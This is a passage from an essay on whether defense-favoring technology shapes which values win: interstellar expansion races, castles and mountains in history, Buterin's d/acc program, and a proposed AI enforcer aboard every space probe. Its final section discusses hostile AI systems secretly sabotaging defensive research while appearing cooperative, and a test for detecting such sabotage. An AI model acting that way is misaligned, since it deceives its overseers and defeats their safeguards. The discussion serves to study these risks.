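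Trade makes it harder to win by outgrowing everyone else. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if all other countries traded freely among themselves, their combined economy would be larger and would outgrow it. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output to win this way. Britain's share rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

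Copying is probably the biggest obstacle. Countries behind the frontier can grow quickly by adopting technology invented elsewhere, as Japan, South Korea and China did. To prevent this, the leader would have to stop its companies from selling AI services and robots abroad, which Forethought thinks would take a large, well-coordinated government effort. Much of the world's manufacturing is also in other countries, so the first advanced robots might come from factories the leader doesn't control. In 2026, openly available AI models lagged the best closed ones by only a short time, which suggests that copying is still fast.

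A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that leaks would become much rarer once AI systems replaced the human staff who know the secrets. With a head start of years, or perhaps even months, a small nation could then outgrow everyone else if the others didn't attack it or impose a very strong trade embargo. Strong defense would help protect the fast-growing economy by making such an attack less likely to succeed.

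A single company would find it harder to outgrow the rest of the world. Forethought supposes that the company has a temporary monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of physical capital, compared with about $400 trillion elsewhere. If its machines doubled in number every month, it would overtake the rest of the world in nine months. If each doubling took a year, which is closer to Forethought's estimate for the period just after AI matches human abilities, it would need almost nine years, and rivals would probably catch up first. Forethought now considers faster doubling more plausible, because AI systems might improve greatly before the company began expanding.

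A population of AI systems that owns property might not need a monopoly. Suppose it starts with 1 percent of the world's wealth, earns 10 percent a year and reinvests everything, while humans earn the same rate but consume half of their income. Its wealth would equal theirs after about a century. Christiano considers a related case and expects the AI to gain only a one-time advantage, because humans could also set aside part of their wealth for the long run. That works if they reinvest everything the fund earns, but if they keep drawing on it for current needs, they fall further behind every year.

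An economic lead on Earth could become permanent in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so whoever claims the rest would have vastly more than everyone else. A country with 60 percent of world output might get only 60 percent of this energy, which would preserve its lead but not widen it. But if the first arrivals can block later ones, that country might get nearly all of the energy.

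### Waste, distance and copying

When two civilizations expand in every direction at slightly different speeds, the slower one is the first to reach everything inside a sphere whose width is roughly the distance between their starting points divided by the speed difference. The faster one claims everything outside it. The table ignores the expansion of the universe except as a limit on how far anyone can go.

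| How much slower | Sphere claimed if they start 10 light-years apart | Sphere claimed if they start a billion light-years apart |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 light-years wide | 20 billion light-years wide |
| 1% | 1,000 light-years wide | Wider than the reachable universe |
| One part in a million | 10 million light-years wide | Wider than the reachable universe |
| One part in a trillion | Wider than the reachable universe | Wider than the reachable universe |

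Civilizations from distant galaxies could expand at noticeably different speeds and still each claim a lot of territory. The slower of two neighbors can't claim much, and if both left the same planet together, it might get almost nothing beyond the first few stars. Selection for fast expansion is therefore likely to be much stronger within a civilization than between civilizations.

How much slower a gentle lineage would be depends on how much of its resources it must give up for speed. If frequent stops and fragile seeds mean that the last 1 percent of speed uses up half of every star, as Hanson's model allows, a lineage must either give up that much or fall behind. If a few direct launches can reach the highest speed a probe can survive, the Eudaimonians can keep up and keep nearly all their resources. Sandberg's calculations favor the second case, but they assume perfect conversion of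 mass into energy, which nobody knows how to achieve.

Copying has to be extremely accurate because a single altered colony could start a faster lineage. Suppose probes copy an instruction telling settlers to stop racing and create good lives to 100 billion stars. If they compare three copies to catch errors, and the remaining error rate is three in a trillion, there is about a one-in-four chance that at least one colony gets it wrong. Comparing five copies would cut that chance to about one in a million. But error correction can't repair a badly written instruction or stop an AI system from changing its aims as it learns. Carlsmith worries that agents might gradually come to value growth for its own sake because doing so helps them compete.

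On present evidence, fast expanders could probably win without attacking anyone if they start near slower rivals and leave first. They have no such advantage over patient rivals who leave at the same time, travel just as fast and keep their original goals for using the stars.

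## Does strong defense favor benign values or whoever already holds power?

Unbreakable defenses would protect a cruel ruler's galaxy as well as a kind ruler's. Buterin nevertheless argues in *d/acc* (2025) that decentralized, democratic and liberal politics do best when defense is easy. When defense is hard, he expects a war of all against all that ends in rule by the strongest, and he warns that someone could pose as a protector and then stay in power permanently.

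Vitalik Buterin's main examples are places that are hard to invade. In *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he credits mountains with protecting Swiss freedom even while Nazi-held territory surrounded the country. He thinks island powers tend to value liberty and trade, whereas people on the Mongolian steppe had to conquer or be conquered. He also cites Zomia, the highlands that run from Vietnam to northeastern India.

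But he wants defense like that of Switzerland and Zomia, "not like the lords and castles of medieval feudalism." Few technologies have helped defenders as much as castles did, so his good examples must differ from his bad one in something besides ease of defense.

### Mountains and islands

In 1315, foot soldiers from a few Alpine valleys trapped a Habsburg army between a lake and a steep slope at Morgarten and routed it. Over the following centuries, the Swiss communities kept a degree of self-government rare in Europe. Their safety from attack also protected their rule over other people. Swiss cantons conquered Aargau in 1415 and Thurgau in 1460 and governed them as subject territories until 1798. That year, a French army invaded and set up a republic that made the inhabitants equal citizens.

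The political scientist James C. Scott argued in 2009 that many people in Zomia descend from those who fled the valley kingdoms to escape taxes, conscription and slavery. A king's army could easily collect rice from valley fields, but digging up root crops in scattered hill villages was rarely worth the trouble. Scott thought this refuge lasted until about 1950, when governments gained better roads and aircraft. The historian Victor Lieberman and others doubt that flight from the state explains so much of highland life. Some hill groups also kept slaves themselves, and British officials were still freeing slaves in Burma's Kachin hills in the 1920s.

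Other natural fortresses have a similarly mixed record. Ethiopia's highlands helped it defeat an Italian invasion in 1896, but the country didn't fully outlaw slavery until 1942. In Jamaica, people who had escaped slavery defended the mountains so well that Britain recognized their freedom by treaty in 1739, on the condition that they return later runaways. Japan's rulers, protected by the sea, banned nearly all travel abroad for more than two centuries, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that islands make people open-minded.

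### Castles and cannon

From around the year 1000, lords in much of western Europe built private castles. *The "Feudal Revolution"* (Bisson, 1994) examines the collapse of public justice in this period and the rise of arbitrary lordship over intimidated peasants. In a passage quoted by the New York Review of Books, Bisson describes "a new order of coercive lordship" in Catalonia between 1020 and 1060. The London Review of Books' *The Crisis of the 12th Century* describes later petitions that accuse Catalan castellans, the men who held the castles, of murder, plunder and torture.

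Historians disagree about how new this violence was, and petitions give only one side. But a castle clearly made such violence easier, because it protected a lord from both the count above him and the peasants below, and his knights could rob a village and be home before anyone caught them. Macmillan's *Efforts to Contain Violence* describes the Peace of God, an alliance of bishops, counts and peasants that formed in response to restrain the castellans.

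Castles also helped conquerors. After 1066, perhaps 10,000 Normans controlled an English population of around two million, partly by building castles quickly; the second one at York took eight days. The *Anglo-Saxon Chronicle* complains that two of King William's deputies "wrought castles widely through this country, and harassed the miserable people." When two claimants fought over the English crown after 1135, local nobles built castles to seize power for themselves, according to the Medieval Sourcebook.

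Siege cannon later made most of these castles useless. In 1523 the German knight Franz von Sickingen expected his castle at Landstuhl to hold out for months, but the guns of three princes broke it in about a week. Villages could rarely afford cannon, so the power the lords lost went mainly to the princes, not the peasants. In 1525 German princes crushed a huge peasant revolt and killed perhaps 100,000 people.

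Thick, low walls with angled bastions gave the advantage back to defenders in the sixteenth century, but they were so expensive that only states and rich cities could build them. Siena spent so much on new fortifications in the 1550s that it had too little left for an army, and it lost its independence anyway.

### Whose defense is cheap?

Suppose one fighter behind a wall can hold off ten outside it. A lord with 30 men in a castle is then safe from 300 attackers, so neither a village with 100 fighters nor a count with 250 can remove him. If the wall surrounds the village instead, its 100 fighters can hold off 1,000 attackers, so the lord can no longer take their grain by force. The same ten-to-one advantage protects a petty tyrant in the first case and a self-governing village in the second.

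| Whose defense is cheap? | Against whom? | Examples | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people's | Rulers | Swiss valleys, Zomia | Rulers can take less, and local customs survive, including cruel ones |
| A local lord's | The state and the peasants | Castles in Catalonia | Private violence and extortion |
| A central ruler's | Subjects | Norman castles in England | Tyranny becomes harder to remove |
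| A state's | Other states | Oceans, nuclear arsenals | Free and oppressive governments both last longer |

Rulers have often restricted their subjects' means of defense. Toyotomi Hideyoshi confiscated the weapons of Japan's farmers in 1588, and the Tokugawa shogunate limited most lords to one castle each in 1615.

One reader of the essay *the technology of liberalism* argues that ordinary people mostly need *offense* to be easy. On this view, democracy spread because a peasant could quickly learn to shoot a knight, so elites had to win commoners over instead of oppressing them. The theory that early humans became less domineering because weaker men could kill a bully relies on a similar threat. Another reader replied that arming everyone leads to civil war, as in Somalia or Afghanistan. Both effects seem real, since people who can threaten their ruler can usually threaten each other too.

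The first reader also doubts that encryption protects people from a government, since the police can beat a password out of a suspect. But they can only do this to people in custody, and a government that has to arrest people one at a time can read far fewer messages than one that can search everybody's at once. Encryption therefore still makes mass surveillance more expensive. Buterin seems to have this personal kind of protection in mind when he discusses "sanctuary technology", or systems that keep people safe without reducing their freedom, in *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026).

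Advanced AI could make it much easier for rulers to defend themselves against their subjects. Dictators have needed soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders. In August 1991, an elite Soviet unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* warns that a military of superintelligent machines, and even the whole economy, could in principle be aligned to a single person. That person would have little to fear from a mutiny or a strike.

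### When strong borders protect a tyrant

The Khmer Rouge killed between 1.5 and 2 million Cambodians in less than four years. Vietnam invaded at the end of 1978 for its own reasons, including Khmer Rouge raids across the border. It took the capital in about two weeks, and the invasion stopped the killing. If Cambodia had been impossible to invade, its people would have had to wait for the regime to fall from within.

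Strong defense blocks such rescues, which is a serious drawback, but it also blocks conquests of free countries. To illustrate how the two might balance, suppose a tyranny has a 1 percent chance each year of falling to outsiders who free its people and a 2 percent chance of falling to its own subjects. A free country has a 1 percent annual chance of falling to a conqueror who sets up a tyranny and a 0.5 percent chance of falling to a coup. In the last row of the table, tyrants also acquire armies that almost never disobey, which cuts their annual risk from subjects to 0.1 percent.

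| | Average life of a tyranny | Average life of a free country | Long-run share of countries that are free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borders open to attack | 33 years | 67 years | 67% |
| Unbreakable borders | 50 years | 200 years | 80% |
| Unbreakable borders and obedient armies | 1,000 years | 200 years | 17% |

Unbreakable borders help free countries here because countries were more likely to recover from tyranny by themselves than to fall into it. The result depends on who invades. If outsiders freed 4 percent of tyrannies a year and conquered only 0.25 percent of free countries, closing the borders would lower the share of free countries from 89 to 80 percent. Conquerors have been far more common than rescuers in history, so the first set of numbers is probably more realistic. In both cases, though, obedient armies do far more damage than closed borders.

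Strong defense also protects whatever people have already seized, as it did for Russia in Ukraine. If people expect defense to become unbreakable soon, they have a reason to seize as much as possible first, so the approach of a peaceful era could set off a rush of wars. Strong defense also lets owners hide what they do with the things they control. The reader who doubted encryption imagines someone torturing simulated minds on encrypted computers, where no outsider could detect it.

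### What can grow behind the walls

Safe borders let many ways of life exist side by side, so people can compare them and sometimes move. About 200,000 French Protestants fled to the Dutch Republic, England, Prussia and elsewhere in the years around 1685, when Louis XIV outlawed their religion. Voltaire bought an estate on the French side of the border near Geneva so that he could escape across it if the authorities came for him. If one empire had ruled all of Europe, Voltaire and the Protestants would have had fewer places to go.

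Such escapes require the freedom to leave as well as strong defenses. East Germany lost about 2.7 million people to the West between 1949 and 1961, then built a wall to keep the rest in. A ruler who can stop an army can usually stop civilians from leaving, and a refugee traveling between galaxies would face a journey of millions of years. So having many well-defended states gives people a choice only if something guarantees their right to leave.

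Safety from attack also lets independent communities try things that most of the world thinks foolish, though it doesn't require them to. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without waiting for larger countries to agree, and others later followed. Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971, since nobody outside Switzerland could make it change sooner.

Strong defense also gives people time to think. A society can spend a century debating how to treat digital minds, for example, without worrying that a less thoughtful neighbor will conquer it in the meantime. But it might also avoid the subject altogether. The case for entrenchment is therefore strongest where the first holders of power have good institutions for noticing their own mistakes, and weakest where one person can forbid the discussion.

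### Should good people take all they can hold?

In 2026, a writer who runs the online forum LessWrong posted two essays there, a day apart, arguing both sides of a related question. The first warned against conquering more than one can defend. A capable founder unites many small groups to deal with a problem they are failing to solve. Then the founder dies or loses control, and a worse successor inherits far more power than any of the small groups had. Marcus Aurelius left the Roman Empire to his son Commodus, who preferred gladiator fights to governing. George Washington avoided this danger by giving up office while the system he had helped build was still sound.

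The second essay argued that refusing power just to stay innocent is not virtuous, and that goodness should expand as far as it can defend itself. The writer deliberately chose a hard case, the colonization of North America, and judged that the United States had been worth it despite the atrocities. He acknowledged that stopping the first settlers might have turned out better.

Many readers objected. Some pointed out that American democracy didn't require slavery and massacres, which delayed and weakened it. Others said that a poll of the winners can't justify a conquest, since the people most likely to vote against it are dead. One reader imagined AI systems that had displaced humanity voting overwhelmingly that their own creation had been good. Another noted that the early Soviet communists also had high ideals. The writer replied that he was asking whether to abandon a flawed project or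 stay and reform it, and that he had never defended the atrocities.

The first essay's advice holds up better because people can follow it without being sure that they are the good ones. But one reader pointed out a weakness, which is that divided groups are easier to play off against each other, as the Spanish conquerors did in the Americas. Strong defense reduces this problem because each small group can protect itself, which makes a patchwork of groups safer and reduces the need to unite under one ruler.

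Strong defense makes the second essay's advice riskier. These essays use "defend" to include guarding against corruption and bad successors, but defenses against outside attack prevent neither. If a good government claims a thousand star systems and its successors turn cruel, they inherit all of those systems and the defenses that protect them. Settling empty space at least harms no existing inhabitants, but settling all of it leaves no room for later arrivals with better ideas.

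### An AI enforcer aboard every probe

Some writers would keep the patchwork but forbid its worst outcomes in advance. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. A supplement on governing space briefly mentioned putting an AI guardian aboard every probe sent to settle another star. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) developed the idea in August. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state," which only enforces contracts, protects property and provides defense.

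Forethought starts from the assumption that defense has the advantage in space, so nobody can easily punish a distant colony. It identifies three kinds of harm that a single colony could still do:

- It could join a wasteful race for unclaimed resources, which might favor locust values.
- It could trigger a disaster that spreads to everyone else, such as vacuum decay.
- It could create suffering on an enormous scale inside its own borders, where outsiders couldn't stop it.

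Among a million billion settled systems, even very rare failures would add up, and enforcement from a capital would arrive much too late. Forethought cites an observation that historical empires held together with message delays of up to about three months, but a message from Andromeda would take 2.5 million years.

The enforcer would therefore travel with the settlers. It would be a superintelligent AI system with enough power to overrule everyone else in the colony. It would monitor heavy industry and the creation of new AI systems so that nobody could build a rival. It would let a probe leave only if the probe carried a copy of the enforcer and obeyed any rules against racing. The colonists would govern themselves in all other matters. They could also ask it to enforce contracts with people in other galaxies, who would otherwise wait millions of years to learn that someone had cheated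 them.

This design is alarming when judged by whose defense is easy. The enforcer would be a ruler that its subjects could never remove, so the design's safety depends almost entirely on how narrow the enforcer's powers stay. Forethought acknowledges three main drawbacks.

A bad rule could be locked in for billions of years. Rules that are too broad or too hard to change could prevent moral progress, while a rogue colony could evade or rewrite rules that are too narrow or too easy to change. Forethought suggests long reflection before anyone settles on the rules, and updates when a legitimate vote approves them. But as the universe expands, updates will stop reaching the most distant colonies.

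If every enforcer has the same design, one error could affect every colony. Using different designs reduces that danger but makes it more likely that at least one is faulty. Suppose each design has an independent 5 percent chance of a serious flaw. With one design, there is a 5 percent chance that every colony has a flawed enforcer. Using ten designs nearly eliminates that chance but creates a 40 percent chance that some colonies have a flawed enforcer. Ten designs are therefore better than one if a rogue colony can harm only itself, but worse if it can destroy everybody. Putting three different enforcers in each colony and acting on a majority vote would cut the risk to about 0.7 percent, as long as their designers didn't make the same mistakes.

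**Surveillance.** The enforcer might have to inspect every large industrial site and check what computers are doing. Forethought would allow looser monitoring for minor rules, such as paying taxes, than for anything that could destroy a galaxy. A ban on large-scale suffering seems the hardest rule to enforce without intrusion, because a computer running tortured minds may look the same from outside as one running happy minds.

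Forethought suggests that the enforcers could switch themselves off once every reachable star has an owner and the galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect each other. Most future lives might then be free of surveillance. But nothing would stop a cruel ruler from creating suffering inside an isolated galaxy, which is one of the three harms the enforcers were meant to address.

The proposal also depends on technology that doesn't exist. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all colonies and all of the future, to be well below one. With a million billion systems, each must have less than a one-in-a-million-billion chance of failure. Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and formally verified software could make this possible. It says it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the enforcer would stick to its narrow rules. No present method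 comes close to guaranteeing that for an AI system that can outthink everyone around it.

One reader of the forum version of *A nightwatchman on every probe* suggested expanding in stages to learn from experience. People could receive ten times their present resources, see what goes wrong, and then take another tenfold step, with about seven more steps before they used their full share of the sun's energy. This would reveal many failures while others were still close enough to intervene. But the plan requires everyone to wait, and the enforcer has to be aboard the first probe fast enough to win a race for the stars, because one sent later might never catch up. Whoever controls that launch would have a large say in rules that nobody could later overturn.

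## Can the balance be shifted toward defense on purpose?

People have tried to make conquest harder on purpose for more than two thousand years. In China's Warring States period, followers of the philosopher Mozi developed siege defenses, taught them to others and went to help cities under attack. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* describes this as perhaps one of the earliest attempts to steer technology for the good of society, meant to make aggressive war impractical. In the best-known story, Mozi walked ten days to the state of Chu, which was about to attack the smaller state of Song with new siege ladders. Using a belt to represent the city wall, he repelled nine mock attacks by the ladders' inventor, and the king of Chu called off the war.

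Mozi may have saved Song that time, but his school didn't change which kinds of state survived. Another neighbor conquered Song in 286 BCE, and by 221 BCE Qin had conquered all the remaining states.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

The modern version of the idea is mostly about timing. Bostrom proposed speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing down those that increase it. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned this into advice for governments and other funders. They recommend advancing defensive technologies, which limit the harm another technology can do; safety technologies, which make the risky technology itself less dangerous; and substitutes, which provide a similar benefit at less risk. Their precedent is clean energy, where governments made solar power cheap by subsidizing it, without first having to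 stop progress in coal.

Suppose a dangerous tool will arrive in 10 years and the defense against it in 14, which leaves people exposed for four years. If funders speed up the defense by three years and regulators delay the tool by two, the defense arrives a year before the tool. But if the research behind the defense also brings the tool three years closer, the tool arrives in 9 years and the defense in 11. People are then exposed for two years, starting a year sooner than if nobody had intervened.

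*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful technologies are so intertwined that only ending all technological progress would hold one back in the long run. He thought that attempts to keep military science secret worked for perhaps five years. This is a serious problem for a permanent ban, but in the example a five-year delay would be enough by itself. Sandbrink and colleagues' proposal requires funders to predict roughly what a technology will do and to speed up or delay its arrival, which is hard but much less demanding than holding it back permanently.

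### What Buterin proposes

Buterin named and popularized the idea. In November 2023 he published "My techno-optimism," which Fortune (2023) describes as a 10,000-word response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. Andreessen's admirers included the "effective accelerationists," or e/acc, who wanted nearly all technology to advance faster. Buterin agreed that delay does serious harm but thought the direction of progress mattered as much as its speed. He called his alternative d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential.

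He asks whether a technology makes people easier to protect or easier to harm, and whether it spreads power or concentrates it. He then looks for good candidates in four fields.

| Field | Main threats | Examples he favors |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical defense | War, disasters, broken supply chains | Satellite internet, home solar power, local food production |
| Small-scale physical defense | Disease | Air filters, early detection, vaccines that people can make locally |
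| Cyber defense | Hacking, where reasonable people agree who the attacker is | Encryption, verified code, ways to prove one fact about yourself without revealing others |
| Information defense | Scams and misinformation, where people often disagree about who is at fault | Community Notes, prediction markets, warnings in digital wallets |

Community Notes, on the social network X, is an example of what he means by spreading power, because no official decides what is true. Volunteers write corrections to other people's posts, and an algorithm displays the ones that users who normally disagree with each other rate as helpful.

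His list mostly leaves out weapons. He told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that someone might start building military technology to help Ukraine and find a year later that it was being used in a very different war. He prefers to make societies more resilient, partly because broken supply chains would probably kill more people in a nuclear war than the explosions and radiation would.

Some AI safety researchers objected that this program might work over fifty years but not over five. Buterin called this the most compelling criticism he had received, and his January 2025 update, *d/acc*, adds two fallback measures.

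One is legal liability for harm done with AI. He would start with users, because they decide what the AI does, and extend it to the companies that develop models or offer them as a service, because they can afford to pay. He also suggests holding people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it in a catastrophe. A company with an insecure data center would then have a financial reason to secure it. Such a rule could be harsh on a small clinic that can't afford a security team.

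If liability isn't enough, Buterin wants governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would contain a component that stops them from running unless they receive a signature every week from each of three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could secretly exempt an army or a favored company. But any one of the three bodies could shut down the whole world's industrial AI by refusing to sign, which gives each of them a lot of power under a program meant to spread power. Buterin regards both measures as temporary, since he expects a laptop to be able to do what a supercomputer did about five years earlier.

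Buterin (2025) later wrote in *My response to AI 2027* that defenders should do more to "armor the sheep" and less to "hunt down all the wolves." He was responding to a scenario in which a hostile AI kills almost everyone by 2030. Kokotajlo (2025), who helped write the scenario, replied in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because making everyone wear body armor isn't feasible. He would choose between the two approaches case by case.

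In March 2026 Buterin applied a similar idea to his own field. According to Blockchain Commons, he published a call for "sanctuary technologies" on March 3, and the Ethereum Foundation followed ten days later with a 38-page mandate. Bankless' *Vitalik* quotes him admitting that Ethereum had played "a very limited role in making people's lives better" amid the political troubles of recent years. A month later, in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), he debated Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, on whether anyone can or should steer AI progress.

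### Money and projects so far

Some of the money came from a huge gift of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, that Buterin received in 2021. He gave much of it to a COVID relief group in India. He expected the group to get at most $25 million before the price collapsed, but it got about $470 million. He told 80,000 Hours that the group spent more than half on India's COVID response and medical infrastructure. Another part went to Balvi, a fund for open-source work on air filtering, better masks, early detection and long COVID. In January 2026 he also set aside 16,384 ether, then worth about $45 million, for secure open-source software and hardware.

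Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people start businesses, launched a program for defensive technology in 2024. The company's cofounder, Matt Clifford, called defensive acceleration "one of the most important ideas in the world today." The program paid participants' living expenses for 12 weeks while they looked for cofounders and ideas, in return for an option to invest $250,000 in each company. Founders then got another 12 weeks of help preparing to raise money.

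AI developers have adopted the language too. The stated aim of OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense is to "advance defensive acceleration in biology," according to a critical essay on the subject that the blog The Course Correct posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. In late 2025, OpenAI also led a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio, a young company that wants biological defenses to improve as fast as AI does. The OpenAI Foundation made by far the largest promise in October 2025, when it announced $25 billion for curing diseases and for resilience against AI, without saying how it would divide the money. Governments have spent much less under this label. Britain, for example, announced £8.5 million in 2024 for research on protecting society from AI's harms.

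None of these sums measures protection. The clearest results of 2026 were the software repairs that followed when AI developers gave selected organizations early access to their strongest models. This early access protected a great many people, but it let a few companies decide who could prepare first. Releasing the models to everyone at once would have spread power more evenly but taken away the defenders' head start. Buterin's two aims can therefore conflict. He worries about keeping models closed because he thinks defense becomes unrealistic mainly when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. But he also says that open-source release doesn't make it good to speed up the most advanced AI.

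Another problem is that a company can easily call its product defensive, so growth in the number of d/acc companies may be weak evidence of a shift toward defense. Buterin says that when he recommends something, people in the Ethereum community often change about 10 percent of what they do and redescribe the other 90 percent as part of his vision.

### Near-term safety or selection among values?

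Buterin's stated goals are mostly about survival and freedom in the coming decades. In *d/acc* he wants to build "specific things that make the world safer and better," without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge." He argues that free societies can thrive when defense is easy, and gives Switzerland and the highlands of Zomia as examples. He doesn't argue that conquerors will dwindle, so in evolutionary terms he is mainly hoping for relaxed selection.

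In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he acknowledged the harsher possibility while discussing Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, which imagines an economy of uploaded human minds that can copy themselves. Even if almost nobody wants to reproduce, he said, "eventually whoever does care to reproduce will just take over the population." Competition would then use up all the slack that minds could have spent on leisure and might finally select against consciousness, which he called a real fear.

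He answered that in such a world his first instinct might be to board a spacecraft, leave at 99 percent of the speed of light and stay on the frontier forever, which has nothing to do with defense. If Hanson's other work is right, the frontier is where selection for fast expansion is strongest, so it would be a poor refuge for anyone who wanted a relaxed life.

Buterin's case for accelerating also rests partly on competition. He argues that societies can't agree to slow down, because whoever cheats most cleverly will get ahead. Similarly, he argues that if people compete using AI that needs no human guidance, those who hand over all their decisions to it will win. He hopes to avoid this by merging people with AI through brain implants and eventually uploading. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, compared that to building an airplane around a bird, which would only slow the airplane down. Buterin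 replied that intelligence differs from flight because so much of it consists of dealing with other people, which humans evolved to do. But he granted that competition might eventually remove the human part anyway, and defensive technologies such as air filters and secure software wouldn't prevent that.

### When a shield makes war more likely

A missile shield can make a nuclear attack more tempting, even though it sounds purely defensive. Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 90 percent of the other's. One of them builds a shield that can stop 80 warheads. If its rival attacks first with everything, 920 warheads get through and the shield hardly matters. If the country with the shield attacks first, the rival has only 100 warheads left to retaliate with, and 20 of those get through.

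To be sure of landing 100 warheads after a surprise attack, the rival would now need 180 to survive it, and therefore an arsenal of 1,800. It might instead keep its missiles ready to launch at short notice, before they could be destroyed, which makes an accidental war more likely.

The United States and the Soviet Union took this seriously enough to limit their own missile defenses. A 1972 treaty allowed each country two defended sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and they soon reduced that to one site each. The United States withdrew in 2002, saying it needed protection from smaller powers. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as Russia's answer to American missile defense. In May 2025 President Trump announced the Golden Dome, a missile shield for the whole United States with an estimated price of $175 billion. China and Russia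 had criticized the plan as destabilizing earlier that month.

Some missile defenses can protect towns without weakening any country's nuclear deterrent. Israel's Iron Dome, for example, shoots down short-range rockets. A few dozen interceptors might stop an attack by North Korea but would make little difference against Russia's thousands of warheads, although Russia may fear that the interceptors will one day number in the thousands too.

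The Course Correct draws on the international relations literature to argue that no technology has a fixed offense-defense balance, with missile defense as one example. Even between the same two countries, the balance can change with the attacker's aim. In the essay's invented example, Countryland must spend three times as much as mountainous Nationplace to seize half of Nationplace's territory, but only as much as Nationplace to seize all of it, because Nationplace has too few people to defend everything. A slightly better defense could then lead the attacker to aim for more land.

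The essay also points out that in a rivalry either country might attack first. Suppose Countryland must spend three times as much as Nationplace to attack it successfully, but six times as much to hold off its attack. Defending would cost Countryland twice as much as attacking, so it may prefer to strike first. Multiplying the two ratios of attacker's to defender's cost, 3:1 and 1:6, gives a "compound" balance of 1:2, which favors attack. This assumes that Nationplace would spend about the same amount whether it attacked or defended, which it might not.

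Next, Countryland builds walls that raise the 1:6 ratio to 1:1, and the compound balance with Nationplace becomes 3:1 in favor of defense. But a third country, Stateground, secretly has contagious weapons, which it has never used for fear of infecting itself. The walls would now keep the disease inside Countryland. If that pushes the compound balance with Stateground to 1:50, the geometric mean of the two balances is √(3 × 0.02), or about 1:4, so Countryland's defensive walls have made the region more dangerous.

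The example is contrived, and its result depends entirely on the invented figure of 1:50. An average may also be the wrong measure, because attackers pick the most promising opportunity. But the mechanism is the same as in real missile defense, where protection removes the fear of retaliation or backfire that had deterred an attacker. The essay concludes that "peace comes from statecraft rather than innovation" and that people who worry about catastrophe spend too little effort on alliances, investigation and capable institutions.

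That conclusion fits rival governments much better than it fits criminals or lone terrorists. When someone wants to poison a hospital, it is clear which side will attack, and making the hospital safer doesn't make its neighbors feel threatened. The essay accepts this and opposes only what it calls "naive defensive acceleration," the belief that building defensive tools is most of what safety requires.

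A technology can also preserve the status quo without protecting the people who live under it. If researchers find ways to make AI systems harder to trick into misbehaving, a dictator can use the same methods to make a censorship system harder to trick. Asking whether a technology spreads power catches some of these cases in advance, but researchers can't choose who uses a method once they publish it.

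### Who pays for protection?

A defense that protects everybody is hard to sell. Suppose a germ-killing lamp costs $500 and is worth $20 to each of the 100 people who use a room. The lamp is worth $2,000 to them together, but none of them will pay $500 for a $20 benefit. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) raises the problem that markets often supply too little safety because it is a public good. The d/acc program's preference for open-source designs that nobody controls makes this problem worse, because those designs are harder to charge for.

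Buterin has worked for years on a remedy called quadratic funding, in which a central pot tops up small donations. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations:

funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

If each of the 100 people gives 5 cents toward the lamp, the project receives (100 × √0.05)² = $500. If one person gives $5, it receives $5. The formula rewards broad support, but someone still has to provide the other $495, and one person with a hundred fake accounts could collect the same subsidy. Buterin concedes that this kind of funding has also tended to become a popularity contest, in which well-known apps do better than the obscure software they depend on.

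His newer proposal, deep funding, asks jurors narrower questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to the success of a third. Competing AI models then estimate all the comparisons the jurors didn't have time to judge, and the models that best match the jurors' answers have the most influence over how the money is divided. This should help obscure but important projects. Deep funding still needs a donor, though, and for defenses on a national scale the only plausible donors are governments and a few very rich foundations.

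### Could AI move too fast for this?

In early 2024 Buterin thought AI progress had slowed a little, which made a five-year deadline seem less likely. Progress has since sped up a great deal, so the objection about time matters more now than when he first answered it.

Buterin replies that AI would speed up defense as well. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings. He estimates that better air, instant testing and stronger immunity could together cut the spread of airborne disease 10- to 20-fold. The defenses wouldn't have to be perfect, because an AI already in a powerful position might not risk an attack that could partly fail.

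Kokotajlo agrees that a friendly AI close behind a hostile one could do this, but doubts there would be one. He fears a six-month lead would be too much to overcome, and expects making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months. If the leading AIs were all hostile, they would also design the defenses, and could work visibly on every project except those that would stop them. In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of halting advanced AI, asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-induced delusions before those chatbots appeared.

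Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, was more hopeful. He noted that an AI takeover would probably need years of physical construction, which makes a six-month lag less serious. He also suggested a test for sabotage. A company would ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts draw up their own list. A good idea that appears only on the human list would be suspicious. Kokotajlo replied that people would argue endlessly about whether an omission was sabotage, much as they now argue about the conduct of AI companies. His doubt seems more justified for a company that already trusts its AI than for one whose staff actively look for sabotage.

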